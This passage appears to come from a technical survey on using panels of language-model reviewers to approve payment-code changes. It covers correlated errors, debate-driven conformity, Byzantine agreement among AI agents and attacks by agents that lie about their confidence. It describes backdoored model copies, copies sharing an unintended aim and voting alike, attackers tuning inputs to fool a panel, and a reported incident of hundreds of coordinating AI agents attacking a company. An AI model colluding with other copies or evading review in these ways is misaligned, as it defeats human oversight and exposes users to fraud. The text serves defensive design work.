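*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most extreme recent figure, from live trading. It collected daily recommendations on 24 large US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. But when all three gave a recommendation, they unanimously said "buy" at least 95% of the time, so they were right or wrong together depending on whether the price rose or fell. The correlation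 is therefore better evidence of a shared habit of answering yes than of shared reasoning. Code reviewers that approve almost everything would also have highly correlated errors.

### Why the average correlation is not enough

Suppose one kind of flaw fools all nine payment reviewers, and it accounts for 2% of flawed changes. Each reviewer's overall error rate stays at 10%, so on the remaining 98% each errs 8.2% of the time, independently. The majority then fails in

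0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03% ≈ 2.0%

of cases, about 23 times the 0.09% computed for independent errors. Nearly all of these failures come from the shared flaw, and adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't remove them.

This panel has a φ of 0.18. The next table compares it with a second panel that has the same error rate and φ, but in which difficulty varies smoothly from change to change and there is no single flaw that every instance misses.

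| | One flaw fools every reviewer | Difficulty varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Correlation φ | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Effective votes | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| At least five wrong | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| At least seven wrong | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| All nine wrong | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Requiring seven approvals instead of five removes about four fifths of the false merges in the second panel and practically none in the first. The correlation and the number of effective votes are the same for both panels, so the company could not have predicted this difference from either measure.

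*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the correlations between pairs of members do not determine how often all the members are wrong at once. That rate matters because a vote can only return an answer that some member gave. If the members are all wrong at once on 5% of questions, neither voting nor choosing one member's answer can be right more than 95% of the time.

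Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all fail on the same problem. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 may also reflect a wrong answer key or an automatic grading fault, so an auditor should check for these by hand before counting a shared error.

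Question format also matters. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, the share that every model got wrong reached 12.7%, well above the rate for the same questions in multiple-choice form. With four options, one model's lucky guess is enough to hide the fact that none of them knew the answer.

### Testing a panel before relying on it

The payment company can test its panel on past changes whose outcomes it knows and on changes in which it has planted flaws. All nine reviewers judge every change, and a script records which reviewers were wrong. The company needs to record results for flawed and sound changes separately, because reviewers who all tend to miss theft may still raise false alarms independently of one another.

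Kohli's estimate of the number of effective votes settled after about 200 items, but those judges erred on roughly a third of them. Reviewers with a 10% error rate would each make only about 20 errors on 200 flawed changes, and if 2% of flawed changes fool every reviewer, about four of the 200 will. If none of *n* flawed changes fools the whole panel, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 2% therefore takes about 150 flawed changes, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

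The company should count how many changes fooled none of the reviewers, one, two, and so on up to nine, and look at what the worst cases have in common. In *Taxi* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 each judged the same 2,737 warnings from a program that scans code for security weaknesses, and half of their shared errors came from a single repository. An average over all the repositories would have made the panel look weaker than it was on most of the code and stronger than it was on that one project.

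Planted flaws cover only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought of. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a partial check that needs no known answers. Each model judges a statement and its opposite, such as "this change can charge a customer twice" and "this change cannot charge a customer twice". If two reviewers each accept both statements, they must share an error, because one of the statements is false. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so reviewers that never contradict themselves may still share many errors.

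### Faults that every copy of a model shares

If nine copies of one model read the same change, their answers differ only because of randomness in how they generate text. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that as the number of copies grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. If a model misses a certain flaw in 60% of its readings, a majority of nine copies misses it 73% of the time and a majority of 99 copies about 98% of the time.

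An average error rate of 10% can therefore mean different things. If the model misjudges each change one time in ten, voting removes nearly all the errors, but if it misjudges one change in ten every time, voting removes none. Having the model read the same change several times shows how much of the error is random, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples on hard science and mathematics questions. In one set of science results, a model's samples agreed strongly in 77% of entries, and 48% of those entries were wrong. Models from different providers also shared confident errors more often than chance would explain.

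An attacker can search for such stable errors. Text that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others, so the attacker needs to find only one input that works. A *backdoor* is harder for a tester to detect. It is behaviour that someone has hidden in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Every copy has the backdoor, so all nine reviewers would appear accurate, with a low φ, in a test without the trigger, and the first change that contained it could win all nine votes.

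Copies can also share an aim that their developer did not intend. A compromised worker normally has to win over or outvote honest ones, but copies with the same aim might vote alike without communicating. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and roughly 700 agents directly attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Because the agents were in contact, we can't infer from the incident how alike they would have acted on their own. But it makes it hard to defend a threat model in which copies of one model go wrong only one at a time.

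### Programs written independently

Software engineers met the same problem in *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers at two universities. The programmers worked without contact, from the same specification, on a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. In a million random test cases, the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In later work, the same team traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, many of them in geometry.

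In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and kept the 48 programs that passed an initial screen. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs computed the circle that runs through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that had failures to compare, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

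Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and the groups averaged 131 failures per million cases, compared with 387 for single programs. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed, mostly because many of the individual programs were good. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs had no failures, so any group with at least two of them always had a correct majority. That accounts for 10,296 of the flawless groups. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once in the million cases instead of 131 times.

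### Which differences make errors less alike

Using models from different families, the usual remedy, has only a small measured effect against honest errors. In Kohli's panel, the average φ was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

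Gorbett and colleagues found a larger drop in correlation, from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them. They were reading models' internal activity with *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to tell whether a model represents a statement as true. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rearranging the definition of φ shows why:

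P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two payment reviewers that each err 10% of the time, lowering φ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. If the reviewer from the other family errs 15% of the time instead, joint errors rise to 4.3%, which cancels the improvement.

Builders can do somewhat better by measuring how much models differ than by relying on brand. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well pairs of answers compress together, since answers that share more structure compress better, and adjusted for length and the characters used. Models whose answers had less in common also tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Under majority vote, panels of five models chosen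 this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than panels of similar ability. The gain is modest, but the method needs no labelled cases. It has not yet been tested on agents that use tools.

Adding other model families helps more clearly against faults confined to one model. Suppose the company takes three reviewers from each of three families and requires seven approvals. A backdoor in one model controls three votes, so a flaw gets through only if at least four of the other six reviewers also miss it. If those six err independently, that happens 0.13% of the time, whereas nine copies of the backdoored model would approve every time. The families also respond differently to some planted text, such as the forged audit notice that fooled two vendors' models but not the third's.

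Changing the evidence that the reviewers read can remove the source of a shared fault. Withholding the misleading descriptions did this in the tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues. Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian study depended on a document that the prompt left out, or on a court ruling from after the models' training. Models can't recover a missing document by voting. Manrique and colleagues recommend grounding answers in authoritative sources, although they tested every model without access to any. The payment company could show three reviewers only the code, three the code and the results of a test run, and three the code and the company's written payment rules, but each reviewer would then have less information than one that sees everything.

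Rewording the request hardly changes the method. When Kohli rephrased the prompt, reversed the order of the answers or made the models' writing more random, the panel was still equivalent to 2.15 to 2.17 independent votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure to 1.94, perhaps because the models reasoned their way into the same mistakes. Differences in style can also mislead, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures how differently programs are written separately from whether they fail on the same inputs. Running the payment code on sample transactions changes the method more. A comment in the code can't sway a program that adds up the money before and after a transaction, though the program will miss any case that the samples leave out. A model used as a checker may miss the same errors as the reviewers.

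People seem to err more independently than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human answers per item provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison somewhat favors the humans because the correct answer was defined as the one most of them gave. People can also make the same mistakes without communicating, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. A human reviewer should record a verdict before reading the panel's comments because discussion makes errors more alike.

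When errors are correlated, a smaller panel can provide nearly as many independent votes. Five of Kohli's judges were worth 1.96 independent votes on average, about 90% of what all nine were worth. The payment company still keeps its nine reviewers because it wants to withstand two compromised ones, which depends on the actual number of votes. In a panel of five that needs three approvals, two compromised reviewers can get a flawed change approved if at least one of the three honest reviewers misses the flaw. This happens 27% of the time if the honest reviewers' errors are independent. In a panel of nine that needs five approvals, at least three of the seven honest reviewers must miss it, which happens 2.6% of the time under the same assumption. The company takes three reviewers from each of three families. Instead of adding more, it spends the money on test runs and on a human who reads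 every change to the code that moves money.

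## Letting instances exchange answers and reach agreement

The payment company's nine reviewers vote without seeing one another's verdicts. Many systems instead use *debate*, in which each instance answers, reads the others' answers and answers again, often for several rounds, before a vote decides the output. A reviewer that overlooked a rounding error may notice it after another reviewer points out the line. But a reviewer that found the error may also drop its objection because the other eight approved the change.

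### What debate gains and loses

In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu (2024) held ten-round debates among six models. Six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 88% on arithmetic, compared with 53% for one copy answering alone. The gains were smaller on yes-or-no questions (from 80% to 84%) and high-school exam questions (from 73% to 74%). When three copies of the weaker Mistral 7B replaced three of the GPT-3.5 copies, the group scored 69% on the exam questions, below the 73% that one copy of GPT-3.5 scored alone.

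Comparing six debaters with one model can overstate the benefit of debate, because six models that only voted might also beat one. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), Choi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debating and answering independently when both used the same method of combining answers. In *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (2025), Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that the methods didn't consistently beat simpler single-agent strategies, even with more computation.

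The best evidence for exchanging answers is in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), which reports 6,925 debates in which three copies of one model answered multiple-choice questions. Debate turned a correct first majority into a wrong one 253 times. Always keeping the first majority would have prevented 251 of these errors, but it would also have prevented debate from correcting a wrong majority 804 times. The net result would have been 553 more wrong answers, about 8% of all the debates.

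Some of those corrections may only have replaced an arbitrary pick, because three copies can choose three different options and the researchers broke such ties alphabetically. Nine reviewers choosing between "merge" and "reject" can't tie, so debate would have no such picks to correct. Results also varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2% of its correct first majorities, while one Qwen model lost 48%. No agent in these debates was trying to mislead the others.

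Estornell and Liu explain the losses with a model of how an instance updates its answer. They assume that an underlying idea θ lies behind each answer, such as "this rounding is deliberate". An instance that reads a question x and its peers' answers z₁ to zₙ gives θ a weight proportional to

P(θ) × P(x | θ) × Π P(zⱼ | θ).

If an answer is twice as likely under one idea as under its rival, each peer who gives that answer doubles the odds that an instance assigns to the idea. Five such peers multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, which can easily outweigh the instance's own reading of the question. The instance counts the five answers as separate evidence even if all five peers are copies of one model that made the same mistake. Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar answers grows, the idea they share comes to determine the next answer by itself. They also prove that expected accuracy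 falls as more instances share a misconception. Their proofs assume an idealized language model, but in their experiments, too, models were more likely to give an answer when more of their peers had given it.

Showing each model only five answers, chosen to differ as much as possible, weakened this effect. But an attacker could exploit selecting answers this way, since a false answer unlike any of the honest ones is likely to be among the five. Varying the instances may be safer. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) finds that individual bias and conformity together can lock a group into a biased norm, and that mixing different agents makes this less likely.

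### How a panel loses its disagreement

A debate can leave accuracy unchanged and still make errors harder to find. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven providers judged whether programs were correct, first alone and then in three rounds of debate. In each debate round, every model saw the other six verdicts and short excerpts of the reasons for them. On the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, one round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%. Accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a difference of two programs. When a model changed its verdict in the first debate round, it moved toward the majority it had been shown 96.3% of the time.

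Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. A human who read only the split verdicts would have seen two thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards. Shu also tried an automatic check, which replaced one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. This can change the outcome only when the panel is split four to three. Before the debate, the check corrected the verdict in 8 of 2,037 trials, all on two programs. After one round, it never changed a verdict.

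Persuasion explains little of the convergence. When Shu asked the models to reconsider without showing them anything from their peers, unanimity rose 80% as much as it did in the full debate. Showing them their peers' verdicts without the reasons raised this to 92%. When the models saw random verdicts with stock justifications, 89.5% of their changes still followed the displayed majority. In one debate, a model that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection and cited the majority's opinion as its reason.

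The 291 programs were easier than average because Shu started with 600 and dropped any program for which a model's response was unreadable. This happened most often on programs that the panel disagreed about. One model caused most of these failures, but the result was nearly the same without it. GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after the first exchange, while GPT-4o-mini changed 24.1%, so builders should measure this rate on the models they plan to use.

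A debate also invalidates the safe-lead test. A nine-to-nothing vote is safe against four altered votes only if altering one vote does not change the others. After a debate, one false message may already have changed several votes.

A builder also cannot count on another model to correct the outcome afterwards. Shu reports that in the *Minority Sentinel* experiments, an arbiter model read the whole debate and decided whether to overturn the majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were right. A specially trained classifier reached 81.2% by intervening more cautiously.

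### Collecting sealed answers first

A builder can allow discussion and still keep the independent votes by collecting *sealed answers* first. Each reviewer sends its verdict to the vote counter, which withholds it from the others until all nine have answered or the deadline has passed. The counter then stores the first verdicts where no reviewer can change them. Any safeguard that relies on disagreement, such as sending split votes to a human, should use these first verdicts, not later ones. Shu's results suggest the same precaution for systems that have no debate but ask each instance to reconsider its answer.

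If the parties don't trust anyone to keep the answers secret, they can use cryptography. Each reviewer publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint computed from its name, its verdict and a long random number. After everyone has committed, each reviewer reveals its verdict and number, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check that the verdict hasn't changed. If the fingerprint didn't include the random number, a reviewer could learn a peer's verdict early by computing the fingerprints for "merge" and "reject" and seeing which one matched. Including the name stops a reviewer from copying another's commitment. A reviewer that refuses to reveal its verdict counts as not approving.

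The rule for changing votes after the count should depend on which error does more harm. The payment company considers theft worse than delay, so it lets later discussion withdraw approvals but never add them. This prevents two compromised reviewers from persuading an honest objector to approve a flawed change, though they can still persuade honest reviewers to withdraw their approval of a sound one. A change that the panel wrongly blocked at the start also stays blocked until a human looks at it, so the company loses some of the corrections that Li and colleagues counted.

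In the discussion, reviewers post the file, the line and a failing test, but not their verdicts. In Shu's experiment, models that changed their verdicts mostly moved toward the majority they were shown, even when the verdicts shown were random. Shu didn't test reasons without verdicts, though, and a reason such as "this line charges the customer twice" reveals the verdict. The failing test is more useful because a program can run it.

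### Agreement without a trusted counter

So far, we have assumed that a program nobody has tampered with collects the votes. Suppose instead that three payment firms share a codebase, and each runs three of the nine reviewers on its own machines. No firm will let another count the votes, so each must work out the verdict from the messages it receives. A compromised reviewer can now tell one firm "merge" and another "reject".

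The firms need an *agreement protocol*, which is a set of rules by which parties who don't all trust one another settle on one value. Computer scientists require three properties of it:

- *Agreement*: no two honest parties settle on different values.
- *Validity*: if all honest parties start with the same value, they settle on that value.
- *Termination*: every honest party eventually settles on a value.

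Any one of these properties is easy to get by giving up another. A rule that always returns "reject" guarantees agreement and termination, but its result doesn't depend on the reviewers. A rule that waits until all nine reviewers approve may never terminate.

In papers published in 1980 and 1982, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport worked out how many dishonest parties such a protocol can survive. If parties can exchange messages but can't prove to others what they received, *n* parties can survive *f* dishonest ones only if

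n ≥ 3f + 1.

The smallest case in which agreement is impossible has three parties, one of them a liar. Party A sends its verdict to B and C, who then tell each other what A said. If A is honest, the other honest party must adopt A's verdict.

| Who lies | A tells B | A tells C | C tells B that A said | B tells C that A said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | merge | merge | reject | merge |
| A | merge | reject | reject | merge |
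| B | reject | reject | reject | merge |

When C lies, B hears "merge" from A and "reject" from C, and must settle on "merge" because A is honest. B hears the same two messages when A lies, so it settles on "merge" then too. When B lies, C hears "reject" from A and "merge" from B, and must settle on "reject" because A is honest. C hears the same two messages when A lies, so it again settles on "reject". So when A lies, B and C are both honest but settle on opposite verdicts. More rounds of messages don't help, because the liar can keep its false messages consistent. The argument extends to larger groups by dividing them into three blocks, with all the liars in one block.

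Adding a fourth party, D, breaks the deadlock. B now hears A's verdict directly from A and also gets reports of it from C and D. If only C lies, A's message and D's report outvote C's report. If only A lies, B, C and D truthfully tell one another what they heard from A, so all three have the same list of verdicts and get the same result by applying the same rule to it.

Nine parties can survive at most two liars, since surviving three would take ten. Anand and Pappas note in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) that exact agreement with *f* liars also takes at least *f* + 1 rounds of messages, which is three here.

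### What signatures and a trusted collector change

A *digital signature* lets anyone check who wrote a message, so C can no longer invent a statement by A. If A signs both "merge" and "reject", B and C can show each other the signed copies, see the contradiction and both fall back on "reject". If every message arrives within a known time, honest parties only need to outnumber dishonest ones. This means 2*f* + 1 parties can tolerate *f* dishonest ones, so nine can tolerate four.

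The time limit matters as much as the signatures. If a message can be late by an unknown amount, nobody can tell a slow party from a silent one, and the protocol has to go ahead without waiting for everyone. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, set out the counting argument for this case. Suppose a verdict takes effect once *q* of the *n* parties have signed it. Two sets of *q* signers have at least 2*q* − *n* members in common. If

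2q − n > f,

at least one of those common members is honest, and an honest party signs only one verdict. Two opposite verdicts therefore can't both take effect. But *f* parties may refuse to sign anything, so the honest ones must be able to reach *q* by themselves, which requires

q ≤ n − f.

Both conditions can hold only if *n* is greater than 3*f*. With exactly 3*f* + 1 parties, *q* has to be 2*f* + 1.

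For nine parties and *f* = 2, *q* must be six or seven. An ordinary majority of five is too few. Suppose that three honest reviewers sign "merge", four honest reviewers sign "reject", and two compromised reviewers sign both. "Merge" then has five signatures and "reject" has six, so two firms could hold apparently valid proofs of opposite verdicts.

A program that everyone trusts to collect the answers removes this problem, because there is only one count. If all the honest answers match, 2*f* + 1 parties are enough, since *f* + 1 honest votes outnumber *f* false ones.

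| Who collects the answers | Signatures | Limit on delays | Parties needed | Liars that nine can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted program | Not needed if it knows who sent each answer | Known | 2f + 1 | 4 |
| Each party for itself | Yes | Known | 2f + 1 | 4 |
| Each party for itself | Yes | Unknown | 3f + 1 | 2 |
| Each party for itself | No | Known | 3f + 1 | 2 |

The figure of four holds only if the five remaining reviewers all give the right answer. Honest reviewers also make mistakes, so the payment company still plans for two. Because it has a trusted counter, it doesn't need an agreement protocol. The three firms do need one, and they could have ordinary software run the whole protocol, with the models contributing only signed verdicts.

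### When models negotiate the agreement themselves

Some systems skip the protocol and ask the models to talk until they agree. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested this with a game that has no right answer. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer it to any other. In every round, each agent announces a number and a justification to the whole group, then votes on whether to stop. The group succeeds if at least two thirds of the agents vote to stop when all the honest agents hold the same number, and at least one honest agent started with that number.

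Of 600 runs in which every agent was honest, only 41.6% succeeded. Most failures were stalls, in which the group reached the 50-round limit without finishing. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen (46.6% against 33.3%). Telling the agents that some peers might be dishonest reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though every agent was honest.

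Ordinary code would solve this version of the game in one round, for instance by having every agent announce its number and then adopt the lowest. The difficulty therefore came from leaving the procedure to the models.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four dishonest agents to a group of eight honest ones. Agreement became even rarer, but mostly because the dishonest agents kept the groups from finishing; the groups seldom stopped on an improper result. In a payment review, a stall that counts as a rejection is much less dangerous than a bad merge, but a system that merges by default when time runs out would turn every stall into an approval. The experiment also made the honest agents' task easier by requiring each dishonest agent to send everyone the same message, which ruled out the trick that defeats three parties.

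Anand and Pappas tested a simple fix in a similar game with 15 honest instances of Llama-3.2-3B. Before a model receives its peers' numbers, ordinary code sorts them and removes the *f* lowest and the *f* highest, as a trimmed mean does. The model then chooses its next number from those that remain. With this filter, the honest agents agreed in about 100% of runs. In one set of ten runs per setting, agreement rose from 10% to 100% with two dishonest agents and from 30% to 100% with four. Adding rounds instead of the filter didn't help. With six dishonest agents, the honest agents never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

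The builder doesn't need to know the exact number of dishonest agents. When Anand and Pappas set *f* to six, the filter produced agreement in every run, whether there were zero, two or four dishonest agents. With none, the filter raised the agreement rate from 60% to 100%, perhaps because trimming left the models with less variation to reconcile.

However, the attack was weak. The dishonest agents didn't know about the filter and pushed toward the ends of the range, so it removed exactly the numbers they sent. The filter kept working even with more dishonest agents than the theorem allows, but this is better evidence that the attack was weak than that the filter is strong. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing numbers inside the honest range. Their game also counted agreement on any number as a success, even if no honest agent had started with that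 number. And the method only works on values that can be ordered, so it could protect an estimate of losses in dollars but not a choice between "merge" and "reject".

Both studies used small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters), and stronger models may well stall less often. Negotiation still wouldn't be a good replacement for a protocol, because a builder can prove that a protocol terminates, while a success rate measured on one model may change with the next version or with a sentence in the prompt. Recent frontier models have taken part in a related test, in which agents solve problems with right answers and some agents lie.

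### Trusting answers by their confidence

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a method, CP-WBFT, that works with six faulty agents out of seven, where the classical bound allows two. Each agent has a confidence score for its answer and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's confidence is higher. The system then returns the answer with the highest average confidence among the agents that hold it.

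This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the faulty, or "Byzantine", agents were weaker models answering as well as they could, not liars. One example was GPT-3.5 Turbo next to one "honest" GPT-4o-mini. In one mathematics test, the seven agents were right 70% of the time before they exchanged anything. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six Byzantine agents must have been right about 65% of the time. Each task had only ten questions, which the researchers had picked because strong and weak models performed differently on them.

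Accuracy depended heavily on the source of the confidence score. One version used a small classifier that read a model's internal activity, and its final answer was right on all ten questions in every layout tested. Another version asked the agents how confident they were, and it was right on three of ten questions in a safety task where every agent could receive messages from every other. A builder who uses a model through a provider's interface usually can't read its internal activity and would have to ask the agents for their confidence.

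An attacker can easily exploit stated confidence by lying about it. If the answer with the highest average confidence wins, one liar who reports 1.0 for a wrong answer beats six honest agents who average 0.9 for the right one. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested this attack on 30 commonsense questions with four agents running GPT-5, two running the weaker GPT-4o, and one adversary that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. With all seven agents connected, average accuracy under CP-WBFT fell from 69.0% to 14.3%.

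The same paper proposes Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each agent ignores what the others say about their confidence and judges their answers itself. It works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours.
3. Each agent scores every answer it receives.
4. Each agent looks at the answers it scored lower than its own and discards the *F* lowest of them, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. The builder sets *F* to the largest number of unreliable neighbours that an agent may have.
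5. Each agent reads the remaining answers, with the scores it gave them, and either revises its own answer or keeps it.
6. The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, six in the experiments.

Suppose *F* is 2 and a reviewer scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. It discards the answers it scored 0.3 and 0.4 and reads the other two. On the commonsense questions, SAC's average accuracy started and ended at 69.5%. That average includes the adversary's wrong answers, so the honest agents were right about 81% of the time. The test had so few questions that each one moved an agent's score by more than three points, but larger tests on open models showed the same pattern. On 500 mathematics problems, CP-WBFT fell from 56.6% to 45.5%, while SAC rose from 55.7% to 62.1%.

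SAC's guarantee concerns the scores of answers, not their truth. If the network has enough connections and no reliable agent has more than *F* unreliable neighbours, a reliable agent keeps only answers that score at least as high as the worst answer from another reliable agent. A persuasive false answer can meet that standard. An agent that is confidently wrong may also give correct answers low scores and discard them, a limitation stated in the paper. Because each agent has to read an answer to score it, text that misleads the agent could raise the answer's score. The experiments didn't test this. Their adversary repeated answers from a weak model and exaggerated its confidence, which SAC doesn't use.

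Exchanging answers can also make honest instances less accurate. In the test with the strongest model, four honest instances of GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries worked on problems from a mathematics competition. Before the exchange, all four honest instances solved every problem. Afterwards, their accuracy was 10% under CP-WBFT and 93% under SAC. A trusted program that counted the first answers would have been right every time, because four correct answers outvote three. It would also have needed only seven model calls per problem, while SAC needs 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91. SAC makes more sense where no such program exists, or where weaker agents can learn from the exchange. In the test on 500 problems, the weak agents improved from 42% to 55%.

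### Scoring the answers without a leader

In many agreement protocols, a leader proposes a value and the others accept or reject it. A dishonest leader can waste a round, and several in a row can cause long delays when every round takes minutes of model time. The group may also accept a mediocre proposal when a better answer was available. DecentLLMs, the system that combines evaluators' scores by their geometric median, has no leader (Jo and Park, 2025, *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*). Workers answer in parallel without communicating. The evaluators then exchange their signed scores, and each computes the combined scores independently. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

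The evaluators need to exchange scores only once, so in the simulation decisions took about 221 seconds however many agents were dishonest. DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult exam questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two kinds of voting on a leader's proposal. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Jo and Park didn't run the voting systems. They assumed the leader's proposal would be the answer ranked about a third of the way down when a vote needs a two-thirds majority, and about halfway down when it needs a simple majority.

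In a test on one question, eight honest evaluators faced a growing number of dishonest ones that gave full marks to a bad answer and none to the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators but chose the bad answer with seven, although the honest evaluators were still a majority. At that point, the bound on the geometric median was 16 times the spread of the honest scores, too loose to rule out this result. The bad answer also contained advertisements and altered numbers, which made it easy to mark down. The honest evaluators still ranked one incorrect answer from an honest worker above a correct one.

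### Validators that follow the protocol and are wrong together

An agreement protocol ensures that the honest parties give the same answer, but not that the answer is right. In traditional systems this hardly matters, because every honest machine runs the same fixed check and gets the same correct result. He and Yu argue that a language model can follow the protocol perfectly and still misjudge the question. They describe a group of AI validators reviewing a request to give a software account write access to a live system. Each validator reads the same evidence, signs one verdict and answers on time, but enough of them approve the request that it goes through and breaks a security boundary.

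He and Yu prove that agreement doesn't imply a right decision. If every validator is honest but *q* of them make the same mistake, they sign the invalid change, the protocol accepts their signatures, and everyone settles on the same wrong verdict. Counting the signatures differently can't prevent this, because a valid change could have produced the same signatures, and a rule based only on signatures has to treat the two cases alike. A guarantee requires something more, such as a reliable test of the change itself or a limit on how many validators make the same mistake.

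The paper adds such a limit to the classical conditions. Let *e* be the largest number of honest validators that endorse the same invalid change, except with some small probability that the builder chooses. Let *u* be the largest number of honest validators that fail to support a valid change, with a similar exception. The threshold *q* must then satisfy three conditions:

- q > f + e, so that an invalid change can't collect enough signatures.
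- 2q − n > f, so that two opposite verdicts can't both take effect.
- q ≤ n − f − u, so that a valid change can still pass.

With the three firms' nine reviewers and *f* = 2, a threshold of six allows *e* = 3 and *u* = 1, and a threshold of seven allows *e* = 4 and *u* = 0. The firms could also add two honest reviewers and require seven approvals out of eleven. If honest reviewers err independently 10% of the time, this larger group lets a flawed change through 0.09% of the time, and two obstructive reviewers can block 5% of sound changes. Both figures are lower than the 0.27% and 15% for six approvals out of nine.

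These figures are much too optimistic if the reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose that 2% of flawed changes fool every honest reviewer, and the firms want the risk of merging a flawed change to be below 2%. Then *e* is seven and *q* must exceed nine, which is impossible on a panel of nine. He and Yu show that extra copies of the same model can't lower the risk below the chance of the shared fault, as long as the copies have enough votes to pass a change by themselves.

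The firms can estimate *e* and *u* with the same kind of test that measures shared errors, using changes whose correct verdict they know. He and Yu recommend repeating this about every 30 days, and immediately when a model or one of its tools changes. If the estimate has expired, a request should go to a human or have to meet a stricter threshold.

An estimate of *e* from ordinary changes may still be far too low if an attacker practises on a private copy of the panel and submits only the rare change that fools most of it. The firms should therefore include in the test set changes that someone has revised repeatedly until they got past the reviewers, and should estimate *e* separately for those changes.

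## Checking that each instance ran the stated model on the stated input

The payment company measured its reviewers' error rates on particular models, and those rates don't apply to another model that a provider serves under the same name. Suppose one provider is overloaded and sends its three reviewers' requests to a cheaper model that errs 25% of the time. A majority of the nine reviewers is then wrong in 0.46% of verdicts instead of 0.09%, even if all errors are independent.

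*Inference* means running a trained model to get an output. *Inference verification* means checking that a provider ran the stated model on the stated input. It matters whenever instances run on machines the user doesn't control, because the user receives only text and some accompanying data. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that the provider gives no evidence for the model name in that data.

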